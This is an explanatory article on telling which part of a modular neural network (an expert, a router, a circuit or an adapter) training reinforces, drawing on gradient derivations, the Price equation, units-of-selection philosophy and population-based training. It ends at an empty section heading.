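# How to find which part of a modular AI system training reinforces

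## What it means for training to reinforce a component

A modular AI system has parts that can do different jobs. Some are separate sub-networks or add-on modules that an engineer put there, and others are groups of connected units that took on a job during training. Most such systems are neural networks, which use a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training measures how badly the system performs, adjusts the weights to improve that measurement, and repeats this many thousands of times. When researchers find an ability or habit in a trained system, they often want to know which part training built up to produce it. Engineers who hope to shrink or repair a model need to know this, and so do safety researchers who want to find out whether training rewarded a bad habit or merely failed to prevent it.

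Suppose a language model solves more arithmetic problems after extra training on mathematics. One of its layers holds eight sub-networks, called experts, of which the model uses two at a time. After the training, expert 5 is active on most of the tokens (words, digits and pieces of words) in arithmetic problems. Several different changes could explain these observations, so they don't by themselves show that training reinforced expert 5. The weights inside expert 5 may have changed so that it computes sums better. Expert 5 may have been able to handle digits all along, and the small network that assigns tokens to experts now sends it more of them. The gain may have come from a chain of parts across several layers that lines up the digits and carries the tens, with expert 5 as one link. Or the whole model may have improved slightly, and expert 5 is simply where digits are sent.

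### How training changes weights

A language model reads a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training code compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The loss is the number that scores the miss. For next-token prediction it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11. The code then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up by a tiny amount. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its slope:

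$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ is the set of all the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. In practice, the code averages the gradient over a random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

A training update changes every weight for which the loss has a nonzero slope, which in a large network can mean billions of weights for one batch. This happens even when the model's top guess for the next word is right, because the loss is still above zero. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a paper in the philosophy of mind, gives the usual simpler account, in which the algorithm updates the weights that led to a wrong guess. That account is fine for most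 purposes, but it is misleading when the aim is to find which component training reinforces.

Many models then go through a stage of training on reward. The model writes a whole answer, something scores it, and the update makes that answer more or less likely in future. In its simplest form the change is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla \log p(\text{answer})$$

where r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward of other attempts at the same problem, and p(answer) is the probability that the model gave to the answer it wrote. An answer that beats the baseline becomes more likely as a whole, including its detours and its pleasantries. The score may come from an automatic check of the final number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback it comes from a second model, which, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes, developers train on people's preferences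 so that it predicts how people would rank any output.

### Parts that designers draw and parts that researchers find

Most language models are transformers, a design that stacks dozens of similar layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another (from the first digit of a number to the place where the sum will go, say), and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. In a mixture-of-experts layer, several feed-forward networks stand where there would otherwise be one. These are the experts. A router, itself a small network, scores the experts for each token, picks the few with the highest scores and gives each a weight. The output of the layer for a token x is then

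$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where E_i(x) is what expert i computes and g_i(x) is the weight that the router gives it. An adapter is another part of this designed kind: a small set of new weights that engineers add to a finished model and train while the original weights stay fixed.

The code defines the boundaries of an expert, a router, a head or an adapter, but researchers have to discover circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network consisting of a set of directions in neuron activations, each of which responds to something recognisable, and the weights that connect these directions. Its standard example is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. Earlier neurons that detect lines and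 simpler curves feed into this family, which in turn feeds into later neurons that detect circles and spirals.

The group used seven lines of argument to show that these neurons detect curves. They generated images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible, looked at which photographs made them fire strongly, and rotated those photographs until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbour started. They also set the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got much the same behaviour. They still had to use judgement to decide where the circuit ended, because they could not explain the role of many smaller connections leading in and out of it.

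Dividing a network into single neurons does not settle the boundary either. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no visible feature in common. Such a neuron belongs to more than one computation, so whether training reinforced it has no single answer unless we specify a set of inputs.

A circuit is defined by its function, though its boundaries are often blurry. Designed parts have clear boundaries, but nothing in the design of a mixture-of-experts layer ensures that each expert will learn one skill. If arithmetic runs through half of expert 5, a third of expert 2 and four attention heads, then asking which expert training reinforced won't identify all the components that do arithmetic.

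### Three claims inside one word

"Training reinforced expert 5" can mean that the expert's weights changed, that it gained influence on the model's behaviour, or that it gained influence because what it does lowers the loss or raises the reward. People switch between these meanings without noticing, even though each can be true when another is false.

A change in a component's weights is the easiest sign of reinforcement to detect and the least informative. Comparing two saved checkpoints from an ordinary run will show changes in almost every component. Many training recipes shrink all weights slightly at every step, whether or not they matter to the output. An expert's weights can also change substantially before the router starts sending its tokens to another expert, leaving the new weights unused.

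Influence has to do with behaviour. It needs a component c, a set of inputs D and a way of taking c out of action, and one can write it as

$$I(c, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f(x),\, f_{-c}(x)\big)$$

where f(x) is the output of the model, f₋c(x) is its output with the contribution of c removed or replaced, |D| is the number of inputs, and d measures how far apart the two outputs are. Reinforcement in the sense of gained influence means that this quantity is larger after training than before. Suppose, as a crude measure, that removing expert 5 used to cost the model 2 percentage points of accuracy in arithmetic and now costs it 15. Then training reinforced expert 5 for arithmetic. On French poetry the figure may well have fallen.

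Redwood Research, a nonprofit group that works on AI safety, uses nearly the same idea in its 2025 behavioural selection model, which tries to predict what motivations an AI will have after training. The model describes selection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A pattern's influence is the degree to which it is counterfactually responsible for those actions, so a pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the probabilities of actions across many contexts. A pattern is selected if it gains influence, whether by luck or by being useful. A cognitive pattern need not match any module the designer defined, since it could run through several experts or be a small part of one.

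An expert can gain influence without any change to its own weights. Suppose we freeze expert 5 and train the rest of the model. If the router learns to send expert 5 more digits, I(c, D) rises. It also rises if earlier layers start to deliver the digits in a form that expert 5 could already use. In both cases training has reinforced expert 5, although the learning took place in other parts of the model.

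The hardest of the three questions to answer is whether training favoured a component for its effect, and this is usually the one people care about. An expert may gain influence for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. For example, designers of mixture-of-experts models commonly add a term to the loss that penalises uneven use of the experts. If expert 5 was idle early in training, that term would push tokens towards it regardless of what it did with them. Similarly, when training rewards whole answers, a component that produces the phrase "let me double-check" gains along with the component that did the sum, as long as both contribute to answers that score well, even if the phrase never leads to a correction. Philosophers of biology make a similar distinction between "selection of" and "selection for". Answering the question requires knowing what would have happened in training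 if the component had done something else, which can't be learned directly by inspecting the finished model.

### Lloyd's four questions

Biologists faced a similar problem decades earlier. When slow deer get caught and a herd becomes faster, does natural selection act on the deer, their genes or the herd? The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argued that disputes over "the" unit of selection had confused four separate questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005, revised 2024) describes. The first is what interacts with the environment as a cohesive whole, so that copying becomes uneven. Biologists call this the interactor. The second is what passes on its structure in copying, which they call the replicator. The third is what benefits in the long run, and the fourth is what displays the resulting adaptation. In the simple case of the deer, the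 animal is the interactor and its genes are the replicators.

Only some of this carries over to training.

The interactor question carries over to training fairly well, with the loss or the reward as the environment. The training code scores only the whole model's final outputs, but the biological question covers more than direct contact with the environment. Researchers who study group selection use a regression to test whether a group's traits account for differences in individuals' success beyond what the individuals' own traits account for. The parallel question for expert 5 is whether its activity makes a difference to the loss that the activity of other parts does not already explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, Heisler and Damuth, who introduced the regression in 1987, cautioned that it cannot demonstrate causes by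 itself, and the same caution applies here.

Training can make a model use an existing mechanism more or give it a new one, and biologists disagree about whether to call both kinds of change adaptation. Dark peppered moths existed before their environment changed, and selection made them more common without producing a new mechanism. Darwin's finches evolved beaks outside the range of their ancestors' through changes that built up over many generations. Some biologists call both results adaptations, while others reserve the word for cases like the finches. If expert 5 could already add and the router now uses it more, the change resembles that in the moths. The finches are the closer comparison if attention heads and experts acquired, step by step, a procedure for carrying tens that no part of the earlier model could perform. In that case, the chang​e is an adaptation of the circuit they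 form.

Training has only a weak counterpart to replication. Within a single run, nothing makes copies; the weights persist from one step to the next with small changes. Developers make copies when they save checkpoints, start several runs from one of them and keep the best, but this selects among whole runs, so the components of each run are kept or discarded together. Biologists cannot treat neighbouring genes as separate replicators when the genes are nearly always inherited together, and weights can be linked in the same way. If the gradients for two weights rise and fall together from example to example, each batch moves both, and the training record gives little reason to say that training favoured one over the other.

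We can drop the question of the long-run beneficiary here with little loss, because it does not seem to apply to a network. In biology the favoured answer is a lineage of genes, and an expert has no descendants. *Units of Selection* (Suárez and Lloyd, 2023) lists at least three distinct concepts behind the phrase in its title, the interactor, the replicator and its relatives, and the bearer of adaptation, but has no separate entry for the beneficiary.

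According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common error in the biological literature is to find an interactor at some level and conclude that the adaptation is at that level too. Someone makes the same kind of inference when they conclude that the arithmetic skill is in expert 5 because expert 5 is active on arithmetic and the loss depends on it.

### Whether gradient descent selects anything

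This description borrows the language of selection, and there is a dispute over whether that language fits training. Natural selection needs a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of descendants. Gradient descent on one network has a single set of weights, which each update overwrites. Some training methods do use populations. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe genetic algorithms that test many networks on a task and create the next generation by adding random noise to the weights of the best performers. They note that these methods can learn complex tasks about as well as gradient descent. Selection is literal in these algorithms, and it acts on whole networks.

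The Price equation, a standard bookkeeping identity from evolutionary biology, shows where the difference lies. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in the average of some value θ over a population as

$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, \theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

where w is relative fitness, the factor by which each variant's share of the population grows. The covariance term is the part of the change that comes from some variants becoming more common. The other term is the part that comes from the variants themselves altering. Suppose half a population has θ = 1 and half has θ = 3, with fitness 0.5 and 1.5, and no variant alters. The average goes from 2 to 2.5, and the covariance term accounts for all of it. Now take one network with a weight of 2 that an update moves to 2.5. With only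 one variant there is nothing for fitness to covary with, the first term is zero, and the whole change falls under the second. The average has moved by the same amount in both cases, but only in the population did anything win out over anything else.

Frank nonetheless derives gradient methods from the same equation. He rewrites the covariance term as a product Mf, where M describes how the parameters vary across the population and f describes how steeply fitness rises with each parameter. He then shrinks the population towards a single point. In that limit, the slopes become gradients, and another measure of the geometry replaces the population's variance. For plain gradient descent, this measure is a constant that treats all directions alike. The result correctly describes the form of the two updates, but Frank describes it as a way of partitioning change that makes no empirical claim,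 so it cannot show that a network under training contains competing variants.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's law sorts algorithms into parts without saying which evolutionary process, if any, could implement them. He asks for more: an optimiser should count as a simulation of evolution only if its randomness matches the random drift that a real asexual population would show. To leading order his condition is

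$$W_g = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g)$$

where W_g is the covariance of the drift at generation g, μ is the size of mutations, I is the identity matrix, and V_g is the variance of the sub-population being followed, which plays the part of the learning rate. With a constant learning rate the bracket vanishes, and the condition asks for an independent random kick of the same typical size to every weight at every step. Stochastic gradient descent qualifies once somebody adds that noise. Adam, a widely used optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, needs a change to its momentum term as well.

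Ordinary training runs do not add the noise. Their randomness comes from the choice of examples in each batch, which changes related weights together, whereas independent mutations would change them separately. Grimmer presents his result as a gain for evolutionary biologists who want good simulations, but it also shows how far standard training is from evolution. Mathematics can bridge the gap, but a claim about evolution does not automatically apply to a training run.

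Others doubt the comparison between gradient descent and natural selection on simpler grounds. A commenter on the online essay *Optimisation selective versus predictive*, which classes gradient descent as a selective process, replied that the other examples in that class all involve variation and selection, but gradient descent does not seem to. Another online essay, *Genes did misalignment first*, says that gradient descent estimates a slope and follows it, whereas natural selection is the result of unequal reproduction and involves no estimate. It presents recombination, the shuffling of genes between parents, as the larger difference, because a single training run has no equivalent. *The Vector Grounding Problem* grants that large models go through something like learning but says it is less clear whether they undergo selection of the relevant kind.

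The arguments that the term is apt come mostly from philosophers interested in function. On a common view, the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping explains why hearts were kept. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends this view to language models, so that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* treats learning from feedback as a counterpart to evolution on a shorter timescale, since a process that strengthens behaviour that leads to good outcomes will stabilise some dispositions over others. Both arguments hold without a population, as long as a thing's effects help explain why it is there.

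The defenders seem to be right on that narrower point. A gradient compares the present weights with slightly different ones. Those alternatives never exist, but their calculated effect on the loss determines how the weights change. So it makes sense to say that training favoured a component for its effect, though this alone doesn't identify which component. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* assigns functions to configurations of weights, and the loss scores the whole configuration, so assigning a function to one expert requires a separate argument about that expert.

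The lack of a population matters most when someone infers from a component's survival that it is useful. Among organisms, a trait that takes resources to maintain tends to disappear if it brings no benefit, because rivals without it leave more offspring. Its persistence is therefore some evidence that it is useful. A network component has no such rivals, and if the gradients for its weights are near zero, it can stay almost unchanged until training ends. Experts in the same layer are closer to being rivals than most components are. *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024) defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Experts do compete for tokens, because each token goes to only a few of them, but an expert that no longer receives any tokens remains in the saved model with all its weights.

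## How updates and selection reach experts, circuits and whole models

Reading the training code, configuration files and experiment logs before measuring the trained model can rule out some answers. The code and configuration files list the weights that the optimiser may change and the terms in the loss. The logs show whether the developers trained several models and kept only some. For example, *PopuLoRA* (2026) trains a population of "teacher" and "student" adapters that set and solve reasoning problems. All the adapters share one base model with frozen weights, so no update could have changed an expert or an attention head in that base. Training may still have reinforced one of these components by improving its inputs, as with the frozen expert 5.

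### What one token does to an expert and to the router

The output y of a mixture-of-experts layer is, as before, the sum of g_i E_i(x) over the chosen experts. Suppose that the router's weights g_i, or gates, come from a softmax over those experts:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{z_k}}$$

where S is the set of selected experts and z_i is the router's score for expert i. Write δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to y, which is the direction in which a small change in the layer's output would raise the loss fastest. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, work out the gradients for this layer, holding its input and the selected set fixed.

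The weights of expert j, written ψ_j, affect y only through the term g_j E_j(x). The chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi_j} = g_j \left(\frac{\partial E_j}{\partial \psi_j}\right)^{\!\top} \delta$$

All else being equal, an expert with a gate of 0.8 gets four times the gradient it would get with a gate of 0.2.

The router's score takes one more step, because the gates sum to one and raising z_j lowers all the others. The derivative of g_i with respect to z_j is g_i(1 − g_j) when i = j and −g_i g_j otherwise. Multiplying by the expert outputs and adding up gives g_j(E_j − y) for the effect of z_j on the output, so

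$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = g_j\;\delta \cdot (E_j(x) - y)$$

If moving the output from the current blend towards expert j's answer would lower the loss, the dot product is negative and gradient descent raises expert j's score. The router's gradient depends on how expert j compares with the blend, while the expert's own gradient does not. An expert whose output is excellent but identical to that of the other selected experts therefore gets no rise in its score. The router gradients sum to zero over the selected experts, because the gate-weighted average of E_j − y is zero, so on a single token the task can only shift the router's preference from one selected expert to another.

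If expert j is not in S, neither ψ_j nor z_j appears in the output, so both gradients are zero for that token. The expert may still learn from other tokens. Jin and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which two experts would produce the same output for a digit and the router would give either one the same gate. The model's predictions and loss are the same whichever expert the router picks, but only the chosen expert gets a gradient. The experts' behavior therefore cannot explain why training changed one but not the other.

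These zeros depend on how the layer is implemented. Some layers take the softmax over all the experts, keep the few largest gates and do not rescale them. The scores of the unselected experts are then in the denominator of every gate, so they receive some gradient, although those experts' weights still get none. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a "straight-through" method whose backward pass overrides the choice of the top few and sends gradient to the routing weights of every expert. By contrast, if a layer picks a single expert and takes the softmax over that expert alone, the gate is always 1, so y equals E_j and the task cannot train the router.

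The optimiser also affects how far an expert's weights move. Under plain gradient descent, an expert's step is proportional to its gate. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's past gradients were, which cancels most of any constant difference in scale. An expert whose gate is always 0.1 can therefore move about as far as one whose gate is always 0.9, so the distance an expert's weights have moved is a poor guide to how much the model relied on that expert.

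An expert and its router vector also learn from the same tokens. The score z_j is usually the dot product of the token's vector x with a vector of router weights r_j, so the gradient for r_j is a multiple of x. The neurons on the input side of expert j also take dot products with x, so their gradients are multiples of x too. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, argue that each router vector and its expert therefore accumulate multiples of the same token vectors. They ran the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles through three published models and found that higher router scores went with stronger activity inside the chosen expert. In one model, OLMoE, they also removed the router's direction from the inputs to the selected experts, one layer at a time, while keeping the selection and the gates fixed. In 15 of the 16 layers, this raised the loss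 by 1.6 to 54 times the median rise from removing other directions derived from the same experts' weights.

A change in the router vector and a matching change in the expert are therefore not two independent signs of reinforcement. Ahrac and colleagues then replaced the learned router with a running average of the tokens each expert had received, and sent new tokens to the expert with the most similar average. The model's predictions became only modestly worse, so much of what a router learns may be a record of which tokens it sent to each expert.

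Gradient descent tends to strengthen the links of a working circuit together, even though nothing in the training code treats the circuit as a unit. This happens because the chain rule ties the links' gradients to each other. In a simple chain, a weight a feeds a weight b and the output is b·a·x. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, then the gradient for a is δ·b·x and the gradient for b is δ·a·x. Strengthening one link increases the other's gradient, and if b is zero, a gets no gradient. The size of a link's update therefore partly reflects the state of its neighbours, so a large update to an attention head is weak evidence that the head was the important part.

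### Terms in the loss that ignore the task

When these models are trained only on the task, routing tends to collapse onto a few experts. In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) describe the usual explanation, which is that modules the router picks early train faster, so the router picks them more. They also report that a collapsed model fits the data less well than one that uses all its modules. A module can therefore become very influential because it was picked early, even when a different division of the work would have served the task better. To counter this, they alternated between searching for good assignments of modules to examples and taking many gradient steps on those assignments.

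Most developers add a balancing rule instead. A common one adds this term to the loss, multiplied by a small coefficient:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of assignments in the batch that went to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gave it, from a softmax over all N experts. The share f_i comes from counting, so it has no useful derivative, and the gradient flows through P_i. Writing p_j for the router's probability on one token and |B| for the number of tokens in the batch, differentiation gives

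$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial z_j} = \frac{N}{|B|}\;p_j\Big(f_j - \sum_i f_i\,p_i\Big)$$

This gradient has the same form as the router's task gradient, but with an expert's load in place of the effect of its output. It lowers the scores of busy experts and raises the scores of idle ones, regardless of which next token is correct. It also reaches every expert's router vector on every token, whether or not the expert was selected, unless the load is even.

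Ahrac and colleagues measured how the balancing loss affects the router. They trained two models of a billion parameters from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens, one with the balancing loss and one without it. They computed the cosine similarity between the router vectors of different experts, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the three layers they examined, the averages were 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the balancing loss and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it. They attribute the gap to the balancing loss. However, the run with the balancing loss also included the router z-loss, which penalises large scores and also sends gradient to every router vector, so the z-loss may account for some of the gap.

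The model without the balancing loss still had a balancing rule. It kept a number b_i for each expert, raised it slightly when the expert was underused, lowered it when the expert was overused, and added it to the score only when choosing the experts. Like the loss term, this changes usage without regard to the task, but it is easier to investigate afterwards because anyone with the saved values of b_i can set them to zero and see which tokens would have gone to different experts. The balancing loss instead changes the router's weights, where its effect is mixed with what the router learned from the task.

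Developers can also decide which components learn from a given loss term, by inserting a "stop-gradient" that blocks the backward pass. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, did this in small image and regression models with several routers. One part of their loss rewarded disagreement among the experts, and they blocked its gradient from reaching the experts' weights. They compared 100 pairs of runs in which the routers learned from this term in only one run of each pair. Letting the routers learn from it improved average performance on three of the four tasks. It also made the individual experts more accurate, presumably because the routers now sent them different examples. Veselý and Jitaru note that because the routers and experts were trained jointly, the gain cannot be credited to routing alone. Developers can therefore tell from the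 code which components a term updates directly, but other components may improve as well.

### One reward for a whole answer

When a model is trained on reward, the size of each update depends on the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. The same advantage multiplies the gradient of every expert, router and attention head. Doubling it doubles every step and making it negative reverses every step, but the ratio between the steps for any two parts stays the same. So if one answer changes expert 5 more than expert 2, the difference comes from the derivatives and the optimiser's rescaling, because the advantage is the same for both.

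Components can still receive different average updates over many answers. Jin and colleagues sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem and gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose two of the eight are correct, so the average reward is −0.5. With that average as the baseline, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The push on a weight is its derivative times the advantage, averaged over the eight answers. A weight whose derivative is 1 in all eight gets a push of zero. A weight whose derivative is 1 in the two correct answers and 0 in the rest gets 2 × 1.5 / 8 = 0.375. Because the advantages average to zero, the push equals the covariance between the advantage and the derivative. Any other weight with the same derivatives gets the same push, including one that only affects a stock phrase that happened to appear in both correct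 answers.

Real training code usually adds further multipliers. Some methods multiply each token's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer, and cap large ratios. These factors differ between tokens, but each one scales its token's gradient by the same amount in every component. The gradient reaches the experts that the router selects when the code computes the update, and these can differ from the experts that produced the answer.

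The shared multiplier is a property of this way of training and does not hold for every modular system. In one method that Kirsch and colleagues compared with their own, the controller picks modules by sampling. For the controller, the gradient is

$$\log p(y \mid x, a)\;\nabla_\phi \log p(a \mid x)$$

where a is the choice of modules and φ stands for the controller's weights. The controller gets a single number for how well the choice turned out. The modules get the ordinary gradient of log p(y | x, a), which shows for each weight which way to move. In such a system, the controller's weights and the modules' weights learn from different kinds of signal, and a good result can strengthen the choice of a module before the module itself has improved.

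### Choosing among whole models

Developers also select among whole models when they choose between checkpoints or runs. Jin and colleagues, for example, tested their models every five steps and reported each run's best validation accuracy. Because developers keep or discard all of a model's components together, this selection can make a feature more common among the surviving models even if no gradient favours it.

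Population-based training builds this choice into the training run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They train several dozen models in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and periodically rank them. Under one rule, they replace the weights and hyperparameters of a model in the bottom 20 per cent with those of a random model from the top 20 per cent. They then multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random and resume training. On a set of three-dimensional navigation and puzzle tasks, the method averaged 106 per cent of human performance, compared with 93 per cent for the same number of models trained with random hyperparameters.

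Copying a successful model also copies parts that may not have contributed to its success. One of the experiments trained image generators, each paired with a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The code scored each pair on its generated images, and a successful pair passed on the weights of both networks and all the hyperparameters. A quirk of the second network would therefore spread with a good generator whether or not it had helped. Jaderberg and colleagues also note that lucky discoveries spread this way, because an agent that happens to find something useful while exploring is soon copied many times.

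Selection can use a different score from the one that gradient descent optimizes. In the translation experiment, gradient descent lowered the usual loss, while the selection step compared models on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. An investigator needs both scores, because a feature could spread by raising BLEU even if the gradient did not reinforce it, or the gradient could build up a feature that selection then removed.

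Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, apply the method to language models that train on reward. They explicitly distinguish the reward, which scores a single answer and drives the gradient, from "fitness", which is a checkpoint's score on a validation set. They train eight models at once, and on all four benchmarks they tried, the population did better on average than eight independent runs with the same computing budget. Each model has adapters on a base of 4 or 9 billion parameters, and only the adapter weights are copied between models.

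Their validation sets are small, which limits what we can infer from a model's survival. The set for one benchmark of puzzles has 229 problems. A model that solves about half of them, with one attempt at each, has a standard error of roughly 3.3 percentage points, so gaps of a few points between models may well be noise. Xu and colleagues respond with a stricter rule than the original. If a model trails the best one by a modest margin, only its hyperparameters change. It copies another model's weights only when the gap passes a second, larger threshold. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points to a weakness that thresholds do not remove. Selection favors whichever models are ahead when they are compared, and this can lower performance later in training. For example, a good hand-made schedule often keeps the learning rate high for a long time before the benefit appears.

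What passes from one round to the next also determines the level at which selection acts. Frank separates procedures that transmit learned weights from those that transmit only a starting point. In the second kind, each model trains, the code scores the result, and the next round discards the trained weights and begins from the successful models' original starting weights or settings. Many developers do this informally when they try a training recipe, see the result, adjust the recipe and start again. A feature may then appear in every new model because the recipe keeps producing it, even though the components that carry it are never copied from one model to the next.

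Researchers on learning classifier systems faced this choice of level in the 1970s and 1980s. These systems consist of simple rules of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that", which a genetic algorithm improves. In the Michigan approach, which began with John Holland's group at the University of Michigan, the population consists of single rules, each with its own strength. When a sequence of rules ends in a reward, an accounting scheme passes part of the credit back along the sequence. The genetic algorithm then creates new rules from the strong ones. In the Pittsburgh approach, which Stephen Smith developed at the University of Pittsburgh, each member of the population is a complete set of rules. The algorithm scores the set as a whole, so it doesn't have to divide credit among the rules.

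Each approach has a drawback that carries over to neural networks. Scoring whole sets handles rules that only work together, but a useless rule survives as long as it is in a good set. Crediting single rules is more precise, but the result depends on how credit is assigned, and a rule can get credit because it fired just before the one that mattered. Choosing checkpoints and population-based training are Pittsburgh methods in this sense. Gradient descent is closer to the Michigan approach because every weight gets its own derivative, although it doesn't copy successful weights. When a training project uses both kinds of method, each can reinforce different things.

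### Dividing a rise between training and choosing

Developers who kept records of all their runs can use the Price equation to calculate the contributions of updates and selection. Suppose four runs start from the same checkpoint, in which a feature has a strength of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, the developers keep the second and fourth runs.

| Run | Start | After training | Kept |
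|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | no |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | yes |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | no |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | yes |

The average goes from 0.20 to 0.55, a rise of 0.35. To divide it, start with the relative fitness w of each run. A kept run goes from a quarter of the population to a half, so w is 2, and w is 0 for a discarded run. With θ for the strength before training and θ′ for the strength after it, the change in the average is

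$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \mathrm{E}(\theta' - \theta) + \mathrm{Cov}(w, \theta')$$

The four runs gained 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40, so the first term is 0.25, the rise the developers would have seen had they kept every run. The covariance is the average of w × θ′ (0.55) minus the plain average of θ′ (0.45), which is 0.10. So of the total rise of 0.35, 0.25 came from training and 0.10 from choosing among the runs.

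The answer depends on which values go into the covariance. The standard form, Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ), uses the values before training. All four runs started at 0.20, so the covariance is zero and the whole 0.35 is in the other term. That term weights each run's change by its fitness, as *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains for parents and offspring, so the gains of the two discarded runs don't count towards it. Frank divides the term further, into Cov(w, Δθ), which is 0.10 here, and the plain average of Δθ, which is 0.25. These are the same two numbers as before. Both forms are arithmetically correct. Using the trained values in the covariance matches the order of events, since the developers trained first and chose afterwards. Anyone who reports such a split should state which form they used.

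The same method works at more levels. If the runs had come from two different starting checkpoints, Frank's two-level version would divide the change into a part between the two families of runs and parts within each family. Using each expert's share of the tokens in place of a population share separates the effect of rerouting from changes in the experts themselves. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) says that George Price, who devised the equation, thought selection could apply to collections of inanimate objects. According to the paper, the equation needs only the two populations, the trait value of every member, and a record of which ancestor each descendant came from. Training runs easily meet these requirements.

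The figure of 0.10 does not show that the developers kept runs 2 and 4 because of the feature. They may have chosen by accuracy in arithmetic, or at random. Only one of the six ways to keep two runs out of four gives an average as high as 0.55, so a random choice would produce it one time in six, which is far too often to rule out luck. Even with forty runs and a clear covariance, the feature might only have been correlated with whatever the developers were selecting for.

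The 0.25 doesn't identify a cause either, since it includes everything that happened during training. Gradient updates may have strengthened the feature because its own effect lowered the loss, or because it shares weights with something else that did. Neither number shows whether the feature is in an expert, a router or a circuit. The discarded runs help narrow this down, because a component that changed in the same way in all four runs cannot by itself explain why the feature ended at 0.30 in one and 0.60 in another. Developers who delete their failed runs lose both this comparison and the 0.45 that the split depends on.

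## Tracking which components are used

In mixture-of-experts models, developers can record which experts the router chooses for every token during training with almost no overhead. There is no comparable record for attention heads and adapters, because they run on every token and only the size of their output varies. Usage is therefore mainly evidence about experts and routers, and only indirect evidence about a circuit that crosses several layers.

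### What to log at each checkpoint

Researchers who prune models (delete parts to make them smaller) often rank experts by how much the model uses them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) examines four common measures. Routing share is the fraction of tokens for which the router selects the expert. In a layer that uses two of eight experts per token, the average share is 25 per cent. Mean gate weight is the average of g_i over the tokens on which the expert is active. Activation size is the average length of the expert's output vector. The fourth measure is the standard deviation of the expert's activation.

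All four are worth logging because they can change independently. If expert 5's share doubles while its mean gate weight stays flat, the router is sending it more tokens but weighting its output no more heavily on average. If its outputs grow while its share is steady, either its own weights or its inputs have changed. Output sizes need to be compared within a layer because they vary greatly with depth. In OLMoE, a small open model, Engmann and colleagues found that removing one active expert changed the layer's output 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first.

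Usage by topic or language needs a baseline too. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use the ratio

$$\text{preference} = \frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)}$$

where p(u | E_i) is the fraction of expert i's tokens that come from source u, and p(u) is that source's fraction of all tokens. A value of 1 means that the expert gets the source's tokens exactly as often as they occur. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a public collection that includes GitHub, ArXiv and PubMed, through the open model gpt-oss-20b. A few experts had sharp peaks on GitHub or ArXiv, but in all three layers they plotted, the ratios clustered around 1.

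That model has 32 experts per layer, so each layer yields 512 ratios, and the highest will usually look striking. Anyone who picks expert 5 because it has the highest ratio for arithmetic should check the ratio again on text that wasn't used to pick it.

### Keeping the text fixed

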